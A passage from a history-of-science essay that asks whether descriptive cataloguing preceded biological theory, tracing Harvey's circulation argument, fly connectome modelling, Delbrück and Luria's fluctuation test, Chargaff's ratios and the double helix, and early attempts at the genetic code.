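Harvey thought that even the smallest total was more than all the blood in the body. He was wrong, because it comes to about 3.9 kilograms, and an adult's roughly five litres of blood weigh more than five kilograms. The error does not affect his second comparison, which was that food could not supply the blood whether it took half an hour, an hour or a whole day to pass through. At his lowest rate, the heart would pump 500 of these pounds in a day, far more than anyone eats and drinks. A resting heart actually pumps about five litres a minute, some forty times his lowest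 figure.

Harvey also answered the objection that food might supply the blood, since a cow can give up to seven gallons of milk a day, all of it made from what she eats. He replied that the heart pumps that much blood in an hour or two. Unless blood returned from the arteries to the veins, the veins would run dry and the arteries would burst.

Galen's theory implied that the heart and veins cannot deliver more blood than food can replace. Nobody seems to have checked this for fourteen centuries. The problem appears only when someone estimates a rate of flow, so better drawings of the heart would not have exposed it.

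### Tied arms and invisible vessels

The calculation shows that blood must return to the heart but not which way it goes. To find out, Harvey tied a band round the upper arm of a lean man with large veins. When he pulled it as tight as the man could bear, the pulse at the wrist disappeared and the artery swelled above the band. The hand kept its normal colour and slowly cooled. He then loosened the band to the tightness that physicians used for bloodletting. Within ten or twelve beats the hand was gorged with blood, and the veins stood out below the band but not above it. The looser band let blood in through the arteries but still stopped it from leaving through the veins.

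Harvey used the same tied arm to study Fabricius's valves. He pressed a finger on a swollen vein and, with another finger, pushed the blood up past the next valve. The emptied stretch stayed empty, and he could not force blood back down into it. When he lifted the first finger, the vein filled at once from below. He invited readers to repeat this a thousand times and multiply the amount moved each time to see how much blood had passed.

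He rejected Fabricius's explanation on anatomical grounds too. If the valves existed to stop blood sinking into the lower parts of the body, those in the neck would face the other way, and dogs and oxen would not need them in places where gravity has no such effect. In every vein he examined, the valves allowed blood to move only towards the heart.

Harvey never saw how blood gets from the arteries to the veins. He inferred that it must pass through either direct junctions or pores in the flesh. Some years later he boiled livers, lungs and other organs and searched them, but the capillaries that connect arteries to veins are too small to see with the naked eye. In 1661, four years after Harvey died, Marcello Malpighi of Bologna examined a piece of dried frog lung with a strong lens. A later instalment of *Medical History from the Earliest Times* reports that he saw a network of fine vessels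 joining the arteries to the veins.

Harvey had better evidence for invisible passages between the arteries and the veins than anyone had for invisible pores in the septum. The experiment on the arm shows that blood from the arteries reaches the veins of the same limb. Nobody had shown that blood crosses the septum, and Harvey pointed out that both ventricles contract at the same time, so neither could draw blood from the other. Still, a follower of Galen could fairly have complained that Harvey ridiculed people for believing in invisible pores and then asked his readers to believe in passages that were also invisible. His theory gave Malpighi something definite to look for, so in this case the description came after the theory.

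### What Harvey needed from earlier anatomists

Harvey's calculation depends on one anatomical fact, that the valves at the heart's exit stop blood from returning. Otherwise the heart might push out the same ounce of blood and take it back with every beat. Galen already knew about these valves, and Harvey quotes him on them. Vesalius and Colombo had written about the septum, but Harvey could check their accounts in any heart he opened.

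Harvey's argument depends less on the valves in the veins. Without them, the calculation and the tied arm would still show that blood goes out by the arteries and comes back by the veins. But the valves may have helped give him the idea. The chemist Robert Boyle wrote in 1688 that Harvey had told him the valves first made him think of a circulation. Harvey's own account is different. He wrote that he was set thinking by the valves of the heart, his experiments on live animals and the size of the great vessels, and he brought in the valves of the veins only later, as confirmation. If Boyle's report is right, Fabricius's description of the valves helped lead to the theory, even though Fabricius misunderstood them.

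It is harder to argue that Harvey needed the atlases. Galen knew that arteries contain blood and that the heart's valves work one way. He also knew that a single cut artery can drain the body in half an hour or less, a fact Harvey used in his own argument. With those facts, somebody could have made the calculation in the second century. Harvey may still have needed his training at Padua, where he learned to dissect.

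Harvey used a wide range of descriptive evidence, but he gathered most of it himself to answer his own question. He complained that anatomists studied only human bodies, and only dead ones. In a corpse the arteries are almost empty, because the heart keeps pumping for a while after the lungs stop. He suspected that this had led the ancients to think arteries carry only spirit. Anatomists who worked only from corpses could never have recorded how a heart moves. This case fits Kuhn's complaint about collectors who leave out what later matters.

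Harvey, too, relied on theory. The Blood Project's *William Harvey on the Blood* notes that he often appealed to the principle that nature does nothing in vain, as Aristotle and Galen had. For instance, he assumed that the great vessels must be large for a reason, which helped lead him to ask about the quantity of blood.

Harvey's success also counts against the idea that people must know how a thing arose before they can understand how it works, because he had no theory of how hearts evolved. But he found it useful to watch hearts develop. In a foetus, blood bypasses the lungs through two openings that close after birth, so the two ventricles work as if they were one. Harvey compared this with the single ventricle of a fish, and used both to argue that the heart's function is to move blood from the veins to the arteries. This supports Saphra's more modest advice to look at earlier stages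 as well as the finished thing.

### Anatomy as an experimental science

The historian Andrew Cunningham would object to treating Harvey as a physiologist, because he argues that experimental physiology did not exist until just after 1800. According to a review of his 2010 book, *The Anatomist Anatomis'd*, physiology before then was a purely theoretical subject in which physiologists interpreted the facts that anatomists supplied, and people who experimented on animals regarded this as part of anatomy. The reviewer considers the argument essentially right. It fits Harvey, who called his book an anatomical exercise in its Latin title and said that he learned anatomy from dissections, not from books.

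Cunningham's account describes two kinds of work that went on side by side for centuries, not two successive stages of a science. Its anatomists did supply facts for others to explain, which might appeal to those who think description came first. But the account also makes anatomy a poor example of pure description. If tying arteries and timing heartbeats count as anatomy, then showing that anatomy came first does not show that cataloguing did. Most anatomists also interpreted their findings using Galen's theory, which was older than the findings. The standard story, in which experiment displaced description in the nineteenth century, may therefore describe a change in how scientists divided their subjects as much as a change in what they did.

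### Bernard and the liver

The French physiologist Claude Bernard made the best-known case against deducing function from structure in his *Introduction to the Study of Experimental Medicine* (1865). One of his opponents was the anatomist Georges Cuvier. *Claude Bernard* reproduces a passage in which Bernard says that Cuvier wanted physiology to be a science of observation and "anatomical deduction". Cuvier reasoned that the parts of a living body act only together, so an experimenter who separates them destroys what he wants to study.

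Bernard thought anatomy could show where something happens in the body but not what happens there. He repeated an old surgeon's joke that anatomists are like the messengers of a great city, who know the streets and the house numbers but not what goes on inside the houses.

His own work on the liver was strong evidence for this. Physiologists had assumed that only plants make sugar, and that any sugar in an animal must come from plants it has eaten. Bernard fed a dog a diet without carbohydrate and still found sugar in the vein that leaves its liver. In *Nouvelle fonction du foie* (1853), he presented the liver as an organ that produces sugar. Anatomists had described livers since antiquity, and Galen had given the liver the leading role in his system, but no one could infer from its shape and texture that it makes sugar. Bernard still relied on anatomy to know which vein to test.

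The valves in the veins show that his argument has limits. At least some people, those who have seen similar devices, can infer something about what a one-way flap does, but even they can go wrong. Harvey compared the valves to the floodgates of a river, almost the same comparison Fabricius had used, but the two men drew opposite conclusions about which way the blood flowed. Structure seems to limit the possible functions without settling which one is right, and it limits them much more for mechanical parts than for chemical ones.

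### The wiring of a worm

Biologists can now test Bernard's view on much more complete anatomy than he had. In 1986 John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published a wiring diagram for the nervous system of a millimetre-long worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*. They used electron microscope photographs of thin slices to identify all 302 neurons of the hermaphrodite and about 5,000 chemical synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, along with about 600 electrical junctions.

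The wiring diagram was useful almost at once to researchers trying to explain a particular behaviour. In 1985 Martin Chalfie and colleagues used it to pick out neurons that might let the worm back away from a gentle touch on the head or move forward after one on the tail. They then killed candidate cells with a laser to see which ones the worm needed for these responses. They chose their targets from the diagram, much as Bernard used anatomy to choose which vein to sample, and learned what the cells did from the laser experiments.

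The diagram was not enough to explain the worm's behaviour as a whole. The photographs did not show how strong each connection was, how quickly each neuron responded or, in most cases, whether a connection excited or inhibited the next cell. They also did not show the effects of chemicals that spread between neurons without a synapse. Later mathematical analysis did find structure in the wiring, but *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* reports that one such study picked out several circuits that biologists already knew about. Other researchers have built models of the worm's whole brain that are constrained by its anatomy and fitted to recordings of neural activity.

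### Predicting activity from a fly's wiring

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model of the fruit fly's visual system without using any recordings of neural activity. They started with partial reconstructions of the wiring behind the fly's eye. Because this tissue repeats in regular columns, they could copy the local pattern across 721 of them. The simulated network had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

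They did not know how fast each type of neuron responds, what its resting voltage is or how strong a single synapse between any two types is. They assumed that neurons of the same type share these values, which left 734 unknown numbers. Without the wiring, they would have had to estimate well over a million. To find the 734, they trained the network to detect movement in video sequences, using methods engineers use for artificial networks. They trained 50 versions this way and concentrated on the ten that did the task best.

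They then compared the simulated neurons with measurements from 26 earlier studies. For 32 cell types, experimenters had established whether the cell responds more to brightening or dimming light. The typical prediction of the ten models was right for all 32, and the best single model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that the T4 and T5 cell families detect moving bright edges and moving dark edges, respectively. Some details were wrong, including how one of the cells that feed into T5 responds to a brief flash.

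Lappalainen and colleagues also removed parts of the information to see what mattered. A network with the full wiring but random rather than trained values for the unknowns still predicted cells' preferences for light or dark well, but it was poor at predicting which cells respond to direction. A trained network given only which types of cell connect to each other, without the detailed wiring, also did badly. Historians cannot test whether Harvey needed Fabricius's description of the valves, but modellers can remove a catalogue and measure how much their predictions worsen. In this case, accurate predictions required both the catalogue and an assumption about what the circuit is for.

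The modellers took that assumption from decades of experiments on how flies see movement. They also needed data on neurotransmitters and receptors to decide which connections excite and which inhibit. Their success doesn't refute Bernard, because they supplied the function rather than deducing it from the structure. They used the structure to work out how individual cells contribute to that function.

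Even with both, the answer was not unique. For one type of T4 cell, the 50 models fell into three groups, predicting that the cell would prefer upward movement, prefer downward movement or have no preference. Upward is correct, and the models that predicted it had the lowest average error on the task, but only by a tiny margin (5.297 against 5.316 for downward). The upward and downward groups gave different predictions for two types of cell that feed into T4, so measuring either type would have ruled out one group. The catalogue was useful here because it reduced the possibilities to a few and showed which experiment would separate them.

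How well the method works may also depend on the kind of network. In a separate test, Lappalainen and colleagues made small artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, and tried to predict their activity from which neurons connect, without knowing how strongly. The correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 when a tenth of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when four-fifths did. With rough estimates of the strengths, it rose above 0.9 at every density. Researchers who study artificial networks know the exact strengths and can compute the activity, so they still face the problem Bernard raised, which is to explain what the activity is for.

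Most of these fly results predicted facts that experimenters already knew. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) made a riskier prediction for experimenters to test. He argued from the wiring that six little-studied cell types help the fly see shapes, and that each responds to edges at a particular angle. In *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, Garner, Kind and colleagues (2024) similarly used fly wiring to predict what the fly looks at to find its way.

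Analyses of the same brain can also disagree. Studies that treat the fly's wiring as a map of routes have found short paths between almost any two neurons, which suggests that signals could spread through the whole brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* uses a model of how activity changes over time and finds small, largely independent groups of neurons, so stimulating one group has little effect on the others. It concludes that only experiments that disturb the neurons can determine how far signals travel.

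### The four questions for Harvey and the fly

| Question | Circulation of the blood | Motion detection in the fly |
|---|---|---|
| Was there an earlier catalogue? | Yes: Galen's descriptions, Vesalius's atlas and Fabricius's engravings | Yes: reconstructions of the wiring behind the eye |
| Did the theorist use it? | Yes, especially the valves of the heart and veins, but the calculation and the experiments were Harvey's own | Yes: the wiring fixed nearly everything in the model except 734 numbers |
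| Did its makers work without a theory? | No: most of them accepted Galen's, which was a rival to Harvey's | They had a theory of neurons and synapses, but not of what each cell contributes |
| Could the theory plausibly have come without it? | Yes, from facts that Galen knew, though perhaps not from someone without an anatomist's training | The discovery that T4 and T5 detect motion came from recordings, but the cell-by-cell predictions needed the wiring |

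Harvey's case is close to a counterexample to the claim that biological theory required earlier descriptive work. He drew on earlier anatomy, and the valves in the veins may have given him the idea of circulation. But his argument rests mainly on his own measurements and experiments, and the few older facts it depends on had been known since antiquity.

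## Physicists and the start of molecular biology

Molecular biology looks like the best counterexample to the idea that a science must describe before it explains. Max Delbrück, a theoretical physicist with almost no training in biology, wanted to know what a gene is. In the late 1930s, without first surveying living things, he looked for the simplest thing that reproduces, chose viruses that infect bacteria, and started counting them. By 1953 biologists had good evidence that genes consist of DNA, and a model of DNA that suggested how it copies itself. Francis Crick, who built the model with James Watson, had also trained as a physicist. The physicists seem to have needed only a good question, a convenient organism and simple calculations, whereas naturalists took more than a century to get from Linnaeus's first catalogue to the *Origin of Species*.

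### From atoms to genes

According to Hayes (1993), in *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, Delbrück started in astronomy, moved to quantum mechanics and never studied chemistry as a student. He turned to biology because of a philosophical idea of Niels Bohr's. Physicists can describe light as waves or as particles, but not as both at once. Bohr suspected that it might likewise be impossible to observe an organism as a living thing while also tracking its molecules. Delbrück heard him lecture on this in August 1932. That autumn he became assistant to the physicist Lise Meitner in Berlin because her institute was near a biology institute.

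In Berlin, Delbrück organised private discussions between physicists and biologists. The regulars included Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky, a geneticist who bred fruit flies, and Karl Zimmer, who studied how the effects of radiation depend on the dose. In *Über die Natur der Genmutation und der Genstruktur* (1935), Timoféeff-Ressovsky, Zimmer and Delbrück concluded that a gene is a molecule, or something very like one, and that a mutation is a rearrangement of its atoms.

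They reasoned from flies that Timoféeff-Ressovsky had exposed to X-rays and gamma rays. The number of mutations rose in proportion to the dose, so one hit must be enough to cause a mutation. If it took two, doubling the dose would roughly quadruple the mutations. The wavelength made no difference as long as the rays knocked the same number of electrons out of atoms, so a hit was probably one such ionisation.

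The frequency of mutations then indicates how big a target the rays have to hit. For illustration, if 50,000 ionisations per cubic centimetre give each germ cell one chance in a thousand of a particular mutation, the target must occupy one fifty-millionth of a cubic centimetre. Delbrück's real estimate was a cube about ten atoms wide, containing about a thousand atoms.

Something so small ought to be unstable, because heat keeps jostling its atoms. Delbrück's answer was that the atoms of a molecule cannot drift from one arrangement into another. They first need enough energy to cross a threshold, *W*, and the average wait until heat supplies it is

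waiting time = τ × e^(*W*/*kT*)

Here *kT* measures the strength of heat motion at temperature *T*, and τ is roughly the time the atoms take to vibrate once. The wait is about a tenth of a second if *W* is 30 times *kT*, 16 months if it is 50 times, and 30,000 years if it is 60 times. An ordinary molecule could therefore keep its arrangement for thousands of years and still change occasionally, as genes do.

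Delbrück took this theory from physics but applied it to facts a geneticist had collected. The first part of the paper covers mutation with and without radiation, the effects of time and temperature, and the rates at which individual genes mutate. That part ends with questions for a theory to answer. *Timofeeff-Ressovsky Publishes One of the Key Conceptual Papers* credits the first part to Timofeeff-Ressovsky and the atomic model to Delbrück.

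### What Is Life?

The paper appeared in an obscure Göttingen journal and became famous only ten years later, through *What Is Life?* (1944), a short book by Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics. Schrödinger described a deformed lower lip that ran in the Habsburg family and appears in portraits from both the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. The gene had stayed at body temperature all that time without losing its arrangement, and Schrödinger thought only a molecule of the kind Delbrück described could do this.

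Schrödinger called the gene-bearing part of the chromosome an "aperiodic crystal". Its atoms form a design without repetition, like a tapestry, whereas the atoms in a grain of salt repeat one pattern, like wallpaper. He also suggested that chromosomes contain a "code-script" for the whole organism, an idea that Crick and others later turned into a definite problem. He expected the study of life to reveal new laws of physics.

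Schrödinger credited the progress of the previous thirty or forty years to biologists, mainly geneticists, and said that physicists' contribution had so far been "next to none". He took one estimate of the gene's maximum size from fruit-fly chromosomes, in which microscopists had counted about 2,000 dark bands. He also admitted that most biologists already believed a gene was a molecule, whether or not they knew any quantum theory. They had not needed physics to make this guess, though physics explained why it was reasonable.

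Schrödinger also followed leading geneticists in mistakenly thinking that the gene was probably a large protein. He made a mistake of his own when he wrote that chromosomes contain both the plan of the organism and the means of carrying it out. The biologist Sydney Brenner, quoted in a historical bibliography's entry on *What is life?*, called this "Schrödinger's fundamental error". Chromosomes carry instructions for making the cell's machinery, but the cell needs working machinery to read them.

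### A simpler organism

In 1937 Delbrück went to the California Institute of Technology to learn fruit-fly genetics, but found the jargon too difficult to master in a reasonable time. He then missed a seminar by Emory Ellis, who worked on *bacteriophages*, or phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and went to ask him about it. Ellis showed him a layer of bacteria with small clear patches, each started by a single virus. Delbrück was delighted to find "something like atoms in biology" that he could study with simple experiments, and he joined Ellis.

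They infected bacteria and counted the viruses at intervals. For about twenty minutes nothing seemed to happen. Then the cells burst and each released a hundred or more new viruses. The genes presumably copied themselves during those twenty minutes.

Delbrück's next steps were almost the opposite of natural history. Most phage researchers used strains they had isolated themselves, so they could hardly compare results. In 1944 he negotiated a "phage treaty" under which they would concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, and one strain of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The following year he started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, which required students to show that they could multiply and divide large numbers before they were admitted.

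### The fluctuation test

When a phage attacks a cloudy culture of bacteria, the liquid clears within hours as the cells burst. Later it often turns cloudy again, because a few bacteria have survived and multiplied. Their descendants are resistant too. Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, set out to decide between two explanations:

- *Acquired immunity.* Every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving an attack. Those that survive become resistant and pass this on.
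- *Mutation.* A few bacteria become resistant by chance while the culture is growing, before they meet any virus. The virus kills the rest.

Nobody could check directly, because the only way to identify a resistant bacterium was to expose it to the virus. The answer mattered because many biologists doubted that bacteria had genes.

Salvador Luria first tried to measure whether the share of resistant bacteria rises as a culture grows, as it should if resistance arises by mutation. His results varied so much from day to day that they seemed useless. In an account quoted in the introduction to a 2001 edition of Luria and Delbrück's paper, Luria recalled teasing a colleague who kept losing dimes in a slot machine at a faculty dance in February 1943. Then the colleague hit the jackpot. Luria realised that mutation would produce jackpots too, and that the variation in his results could settle the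 question. He wrote to Delbrück, who worked out the mathematics in about two weeks.

Suppose someone grows many separate cultures, each from a few sensitive bacteria, then exposes them all to the virus. If immunity is acquired, each of the *N* bacteria in a culture has a small, independent chance *p* of surviving. The mean number of survivors is *Np*. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is *Np*(1 − *p*), so it should almost exactly equal the mean because *p* is small.

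Mutation gives a different result because an early mutant has time to multiply. Suppose that one new mutation occurs, on average, in the last generation before the test. In the generation *k* steps earlier, the culture was 2^*k* times smaller, so the average number of mutations was 1/2^*k*. But each of those mutants now has 2^*k* descendants. That generation therefore adds

- to the mean: (1/2^*k*) × 2^*k* = 1
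- to the variance: (1/2^*k*) × (2^*k*)² = 2^*k*

Every generation adds the same amount to the mean, but the earliest ones add by far the most to the variance. Over ten generations the mean is 10 and the variance is 1,023. Most cultures have few resistant bacteria, but occasionally one has hundreds.

Luria started each culture with only 50 to 500 bacteria, so that any resistant ones he found later had almost certainly arisen during growth. He let the bacteria multiply to at least a hundred million per cubic centimetre, spread them on plates covered with virus, and counted the colonies that grew. As a check, he took repeated samples from a single culture. Mixing scatters the mutants evenly through one culture, so these samples should have a variance close to the mean under either hypothesis.

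| What Luria counted | Mean number resistant | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 samples from one culture | 16.7 | 15 |
| 10 samples from a second culture | 51.4 | 27 |
| 10 samples from a third culture | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 9 parallel cultures | 26.8 | 1,217 |
| 8 parallel cultures | 23.8 | 84 |
| 10 parallel cultures | 62 | 3,498 |
| 12 parallel cultures | 30 | 6,620 |
| 87 parallel cultures | 28.6 | 6,431 |

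In the set of twelve, five cultures yielded no resistant bacteria and one yielded 303. Even in the least dramatic set, which had eight cultures, the variance was more than three times the mean. The numbers usually varied even more than the mutation hypothesis predicted, which Luria and Delbrück attributed partly to unusually early mutations and partly to their simplifying assumptions. But the results were clearly incompatible with acquired immunity.

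The cultures with no resistant bacteria also gave an estimate of the mutation rate. If the average number of mutations per culture is *m*, the share of cultures with none should be e^(−*m*). In the largest experiment in which Luria tested whole cultures, 29 of 87, or a third, had none, so *m* is 1.10. Each culture contained about 240 million bacteria, so the rate is about three mutations per billion bacteria per division. A second method, based on the average number of resistant bacteria, gave a rate about five times higher, because a few jackpots inflate the average.

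Theory strongly guided this experiment. Other researchers had seen the same variation and blamed it on poor technique. A careful catalogue of average resistance in different strains would have left out the variation, which was the informative part, so Kuhn's complaint about collectors is justified here. Still, Luria came up with the theory of jackpots after months of puzzling measurements, which he was making to test an earlier hypothesis. The decisive experiment came after he had this better theory.

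Luria and Delbrück acknowledged that experiments on one convenient strain could not show how general their result was. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, point out that another strain of *E. coli* might have given results that were harder to interpret, because of defences against phages that biologists discovered later. Many bacteria acquire heritable immunity by storing pieces of viral DNA among their own genes. An important clue came in 2005, when researchers found that puzzling stretches of bacterial DNA matched viruses in sequence databases. Luria and Delbrück were right to reject acquired immunity in their own bacteria, but biologists needed a catalogue of sequences to discover that it occurs in others.

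### What the physicists inherited

The physicists built on decades of work by geneticists, who had bred fruit flies, named the mutants and mapped their genes along the chromosomes. Before Delbrück worked on genes or phages, the geneticist Hermann Muller had taken up the problem of analysing the gene and suggested, in 1922, that phages might be its simplest model. His discovery in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations gave the 1935 paper its method. In a 1936 essay, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology* (2005), he called the geneticist "helpless" to analyse the gene further and asked physicists and chemists to volunteer.

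Bacteriologists supplied much of the rest. They knew how to grow pure cultures and count colonies. Félix d'Herelle had shown that phages are particles that multiply, and Macfarlane Burnet and Martin Schlesinger had studied them in detail. Bacteriologists had also proposed the two hypotheses in the fluctuation test. D'Herelle thought that phages induced resistance in bacteria, while Burnet favoured mutation. In 1929 Burnet had isolated some unusual-looking colonies from bacteria not yet exposed to phage and found that they were resistant. Luria and Delbrück acknowledged that he had come closest to a proof.

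This inheritance weakens the counterexample but does not refute it, because most of the inheritance came from laboratories, not from surveys of nature. The fly geneticists already had Mendel's theory and collected mutants to extend it. Luria's fluctuation test addressed an unresolved argument with one strain of bacteria and one phage, and used very little of what others had described.

### What the phage group missed

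The phage group was much less successful at finding out what genes are made of. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty, at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, published evidence that DNA could permanently change one type of pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, into another.

Their discovery depended on a classification of pneumococci. Bacteriologists had sorted these bacteria into types for medical reasons, since a serum that worked against one type did not work against others. Fred Griffith, a British medical officer, was studying the types found in patients when he discovered in the 1920s that one could turn into another, which he could not have noticed without the classification. Nobody had compiled it to find out about genes, so it is the kind of catalogue needed to support the claim that description came before theory and made it possible.

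Delbrück knew of Avery's work in 1943, because Avery's brother was a colleague at Vanderbilt University and showed him a letter about it. Hayes gives several reasons why Delbrück and Luria did not follow it up. The effect seemed to be a peculiarity of one species, and a trace of protein in the samples might have caused it. Chemists also thought DNA was a "stupid" molecule that repeated the same four units over and over. But the main reason was probably that they disliked biochemistry, as Luria later admitted. Delbrück and Luria cared about how genes behaved and did not much mind whether genes were protein or nucleic acid.

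In 1952 Alfred Hershey, a member of the physicists' own group, persuaded them that genes are made of DNA. He and Martha Chase labelled the DNA of phages with radioactive phosphorus and the protein with radioactive sulphur. The DNA entered the bacteria, while most of the protein stayed outside. Hayes considers this experiment less rigorous than Avery's. Choosing a simple organism had helped the physicists ask precise questions, but it had also encouraged them to ignore Avery's evidence, which was the best available.

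### Chargaff's ratios and the double helix

Avery's paper prompted the biochemist Erwin Chargaff to turn his laboratory at Columbia University to nucleic acids. DNA contains four *bases*: adenine (A), thymine (T), guanine (G) and cytosine (C). If it simply repeated the four in a fixed order, it should contain equal amounts of each in every species. Chargaff measured the amounts in many organisms. Typical results from that period, as percentages of all the bases, are:

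| Source of the DNA | A | T | G | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 29.3 | 30.0 | 20.7 | 20.0 |
| Sea urchin | 32.8 | 32.1 | 17.7 | 17.3 |
| Yeast | 31.3 | 32.9 | 18.7 | 17.1 |
| *E. coli* | 24.7 | 23.6 | 26.0 | 25.7 |

The proportions differ between species, so DNA is not a single repeating pattern. Yet in every row the proportion of A is close to that of T, and the proportion of G is close to that of C. Chargaff published this regularity in 1950 but could not explain it.

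The last row shows why Chargaff needed to compare species. In *E. coli* all four amounts are close to a quarter, as the old idea predicted, so someone who had analysed only this bacterium, the phage group's favourite, would probably have missed both discoveries. But Chargaff was collecting to answer a question he got from Avery, which was whether DNA varied enough to carry heredity.

Watson and Crick approached the structure of DNA by building models, a method they took from the chemist Linus Pauling. They guessed an arrangement of the atoms, built it to scale, and checked whether it fitted the chemistry and the measurements. The method worked badly when the data were poor. In 1951 they built a model with three chains and the phosphate groups on the inside. Rosalind Franklin, who was photographing DNA with X-rays at King's College London, saw at once that it was wrong. Early in 1953 Pauling,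 the most accomplished model-builder, published a three-chain structure with a similar fault.

By then Franklin and her student Raymond Gosling had taken much better photographs. One has a clear cross of dark spots, which indicates a helix. The spacing of the spots shows that the bases lie 3.4 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre) and that the helix makes a full turn every 34 ångströms, so each turn has ten bases. Franklin's colleague Maurice Wilkins showed Watson the photograph without her knowledge. Crick worked out from a report of her other measurements that the two chains run in opposite directions.

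The bases still had to fit together inside the helix. Watson first tried pairing each base with its own kind, which would not have explained Chargaff's ratios. Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared their office, told him that the textbooks showed some of the bases in the wrong form. Using corrected cardboard cut-outs, Watson saw that an A-T pair has the same overall shape as a G-C pair. This pairing fitted the helix and accounted for the ratios. It also suggested how DNA copies itself, since the sequence of bases on one chain determines the sequence on the other.

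Crick had known about the ratios since meeting Chargaff in 1952, but they probably did more to confirm the pairing than to suggest it. The X-ray measurements were harder to do without, as the two failed models show. Franklin measured one substance extremely well to learn its structure. This was not natural history, since she did not compare species or sort specimens.

### How much did the physicists matter?

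Scientists and historians disagree about how much credit the physicists deserve. The strongest evidence in the physicists' favour comes from the participants themselves. The French geneticist François Jacob, whom Kevles quotes in the *London Review of Books*, recalled that after the war many young physicists were disgusted by the atomic bomb and looked to biology. He said that hearing Schrödinger, a founder of quantum mechanics, ask what life is gave them a certain legitimacy. Phillips (2021), in *Schrödinger's What Is Life? at 75*, reproduces a letter in which Crick told Schrödinger how much *What Is Life?* had influenced him. The book's portrait of Delbrück drew Watson, who had studied biology, to phages.

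Schrödinger's book may, however, have recruited people to biology without supplying a theory. The crystallographer Max Perutz, who ran the laboratory where Watson and Crick worked, thought that few molecular biologists had cared much about Schrödinger's deep question. Kevles agrees that the book probably led more people to work on biological problems than to look for new laws of physics. Nobody found any such laws. Hayes cites the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, who said that the phage group had failed in its mission to find them and that its real achievement was to bring new standards of experimental design and reasoning to the study of microbes.

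Other historians think the usual story leaves out the chemists. Grote, Onaga and colleagues (2021), in *The molecular vista*, argue that it focuses too narrowly on genes. They point out that Perutz, Pauling, Stent and Frederick Sanger were all chemists of some sort, and say that historians need to reassess the physicists' role. Even the phage group had members from other fields. Luria had a medical degree, although he had also studied physics, and Hershey was a microbiologist. According to Hayes, the phage field before 1953 drew about as many recruits from the biological sciences as from the physical sciences.

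Delbrück also had financial support from the Rockefeller Foundation. Warren Weaver, who directed natural science there, introduced the term "molecular biology" in a 1938 report on the research it was supporting. The foundation paid for Delbrück's stay with Bohr and his move to California. It later covered half his salary at Vanderbilt so he could spend half his time on biology, and it helped to fund the fluctuation test. The historian Lily Kay argued that the foundation's programme shaped the whole field, while Pnina Abir-Am thought its influence had been exaggerated. Either way, Delbrück's success is not good evidence of what a theorist can do alone, since he had a patron who wanted physicists to enter biology.

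### What the case shows about order

| Question | Mutation in bacteria (1943) | The double helix (1953) |
|---|---|---|
| Was there an earlier catalogue? | Yes, of fly mutants, along with scattered descriptions of bacteria and phages | Yes: the pneumococcal types and a small table of base ratios |
| Did the theorists use it? | Very little: they needed one strain and one phage | Indirectly, through Avery and Chargaff, but they relied more on X-ray measurements |
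| Did its makers work without a theory? | The fly geneticists had Mendel's theory, and the bacteriologists had rival guesses | Those who sorted pneumococci had no theory of the gene in mind, but Chargaff had Avery's result |
| Could the theory plausibly have come without it? | Yes | Probably: Hershey and Chase found another route to DNA, and the shapes of the bases suggested the pairing |

The fluctuation test is a fair but modest counterexample to the claim that theory requires prior description, because it extended an existing theory to new organisms rather than producing a new one. The claim that description helped produce theory is better supported in the case of the double helix, where two bodies of description helped, although researchers might have managed without either. The physicists, as newcomers, could import a theory without doing the descriptive work where genes behave like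 any other molecule. Quantum theory explained how a gene could be stable, but researchers could not use it to identify which molecule to study.

Delbrück later tried the same approach on a problem with less groundwork behind it. In the early 1950s he left phages to study how organisms sense the world, and again chose a simple organism, the fungus *Phycomyces*, whose stalks bend towards light. As before, he recruited mainly physicists and ran summer workshops. But the fungus took months to complete its sexual cycle, and researchers knew little about its genetics or biochemistry. After nearly thirty years the group had identified the probable type of light-sensing molecule but had not worked out the basic mechanism. Researchers studying other senses had not worked out the basic mechanisms either, so the problem may have been harder. Hayes reports a suggestion that the group would have moved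 faster if it had worked on the basic genetics and biochemistry first, instead of producing many models with little experimental support.

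## How the genetic code was worked out

The double helix suggested how genes are copied, but not how they determine which proteins a cell makes. A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically several hundred long. After 1953 a few theorists assumed that the order of the bases in a gene determines the order of the amino acids in a protein. The *genetic code* is the rule that connects the two. There are four kinds of base and twenty kinds of amino acid, so a single base can't specify an amino acid. Pairs of bases allow 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, which is still too few, and triplets allow 64, which seemed too many.

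The genetic code is a good test of whether reasoning can replace data once a problem is clearly stated, because theorists, experimenters and collectors of protein sequences all worked on it between 1954 and 1966. They could have worked out the code by comparing a gene's base sequence with the sequence of its protein, but in the 1950s biochemists could sequence only proteins. In *Collecting, Comparing, and Computing Sequences*, Strasser (2010) likens the theorists to codebreakers who do not know what any of their intercepted messages means.

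### Gamow's diamonds

George Gamow, a physicist known for his work on the big bang, sent *Nature* the first detailed scheme for the code in October 1953, a few months after reading about the double helix. He proposed that amino acids fit into diamond-shaped holes in the DNA, with a base at each corner. Two of the bases form a pair, either A-T or G-C. The other two can be any of the four bases, which gives ten combinations if their order does not matter. If the orientation of the base pair does not matter either, there are 2 × 10 = 20 kinds of hole, one for each amino acid.

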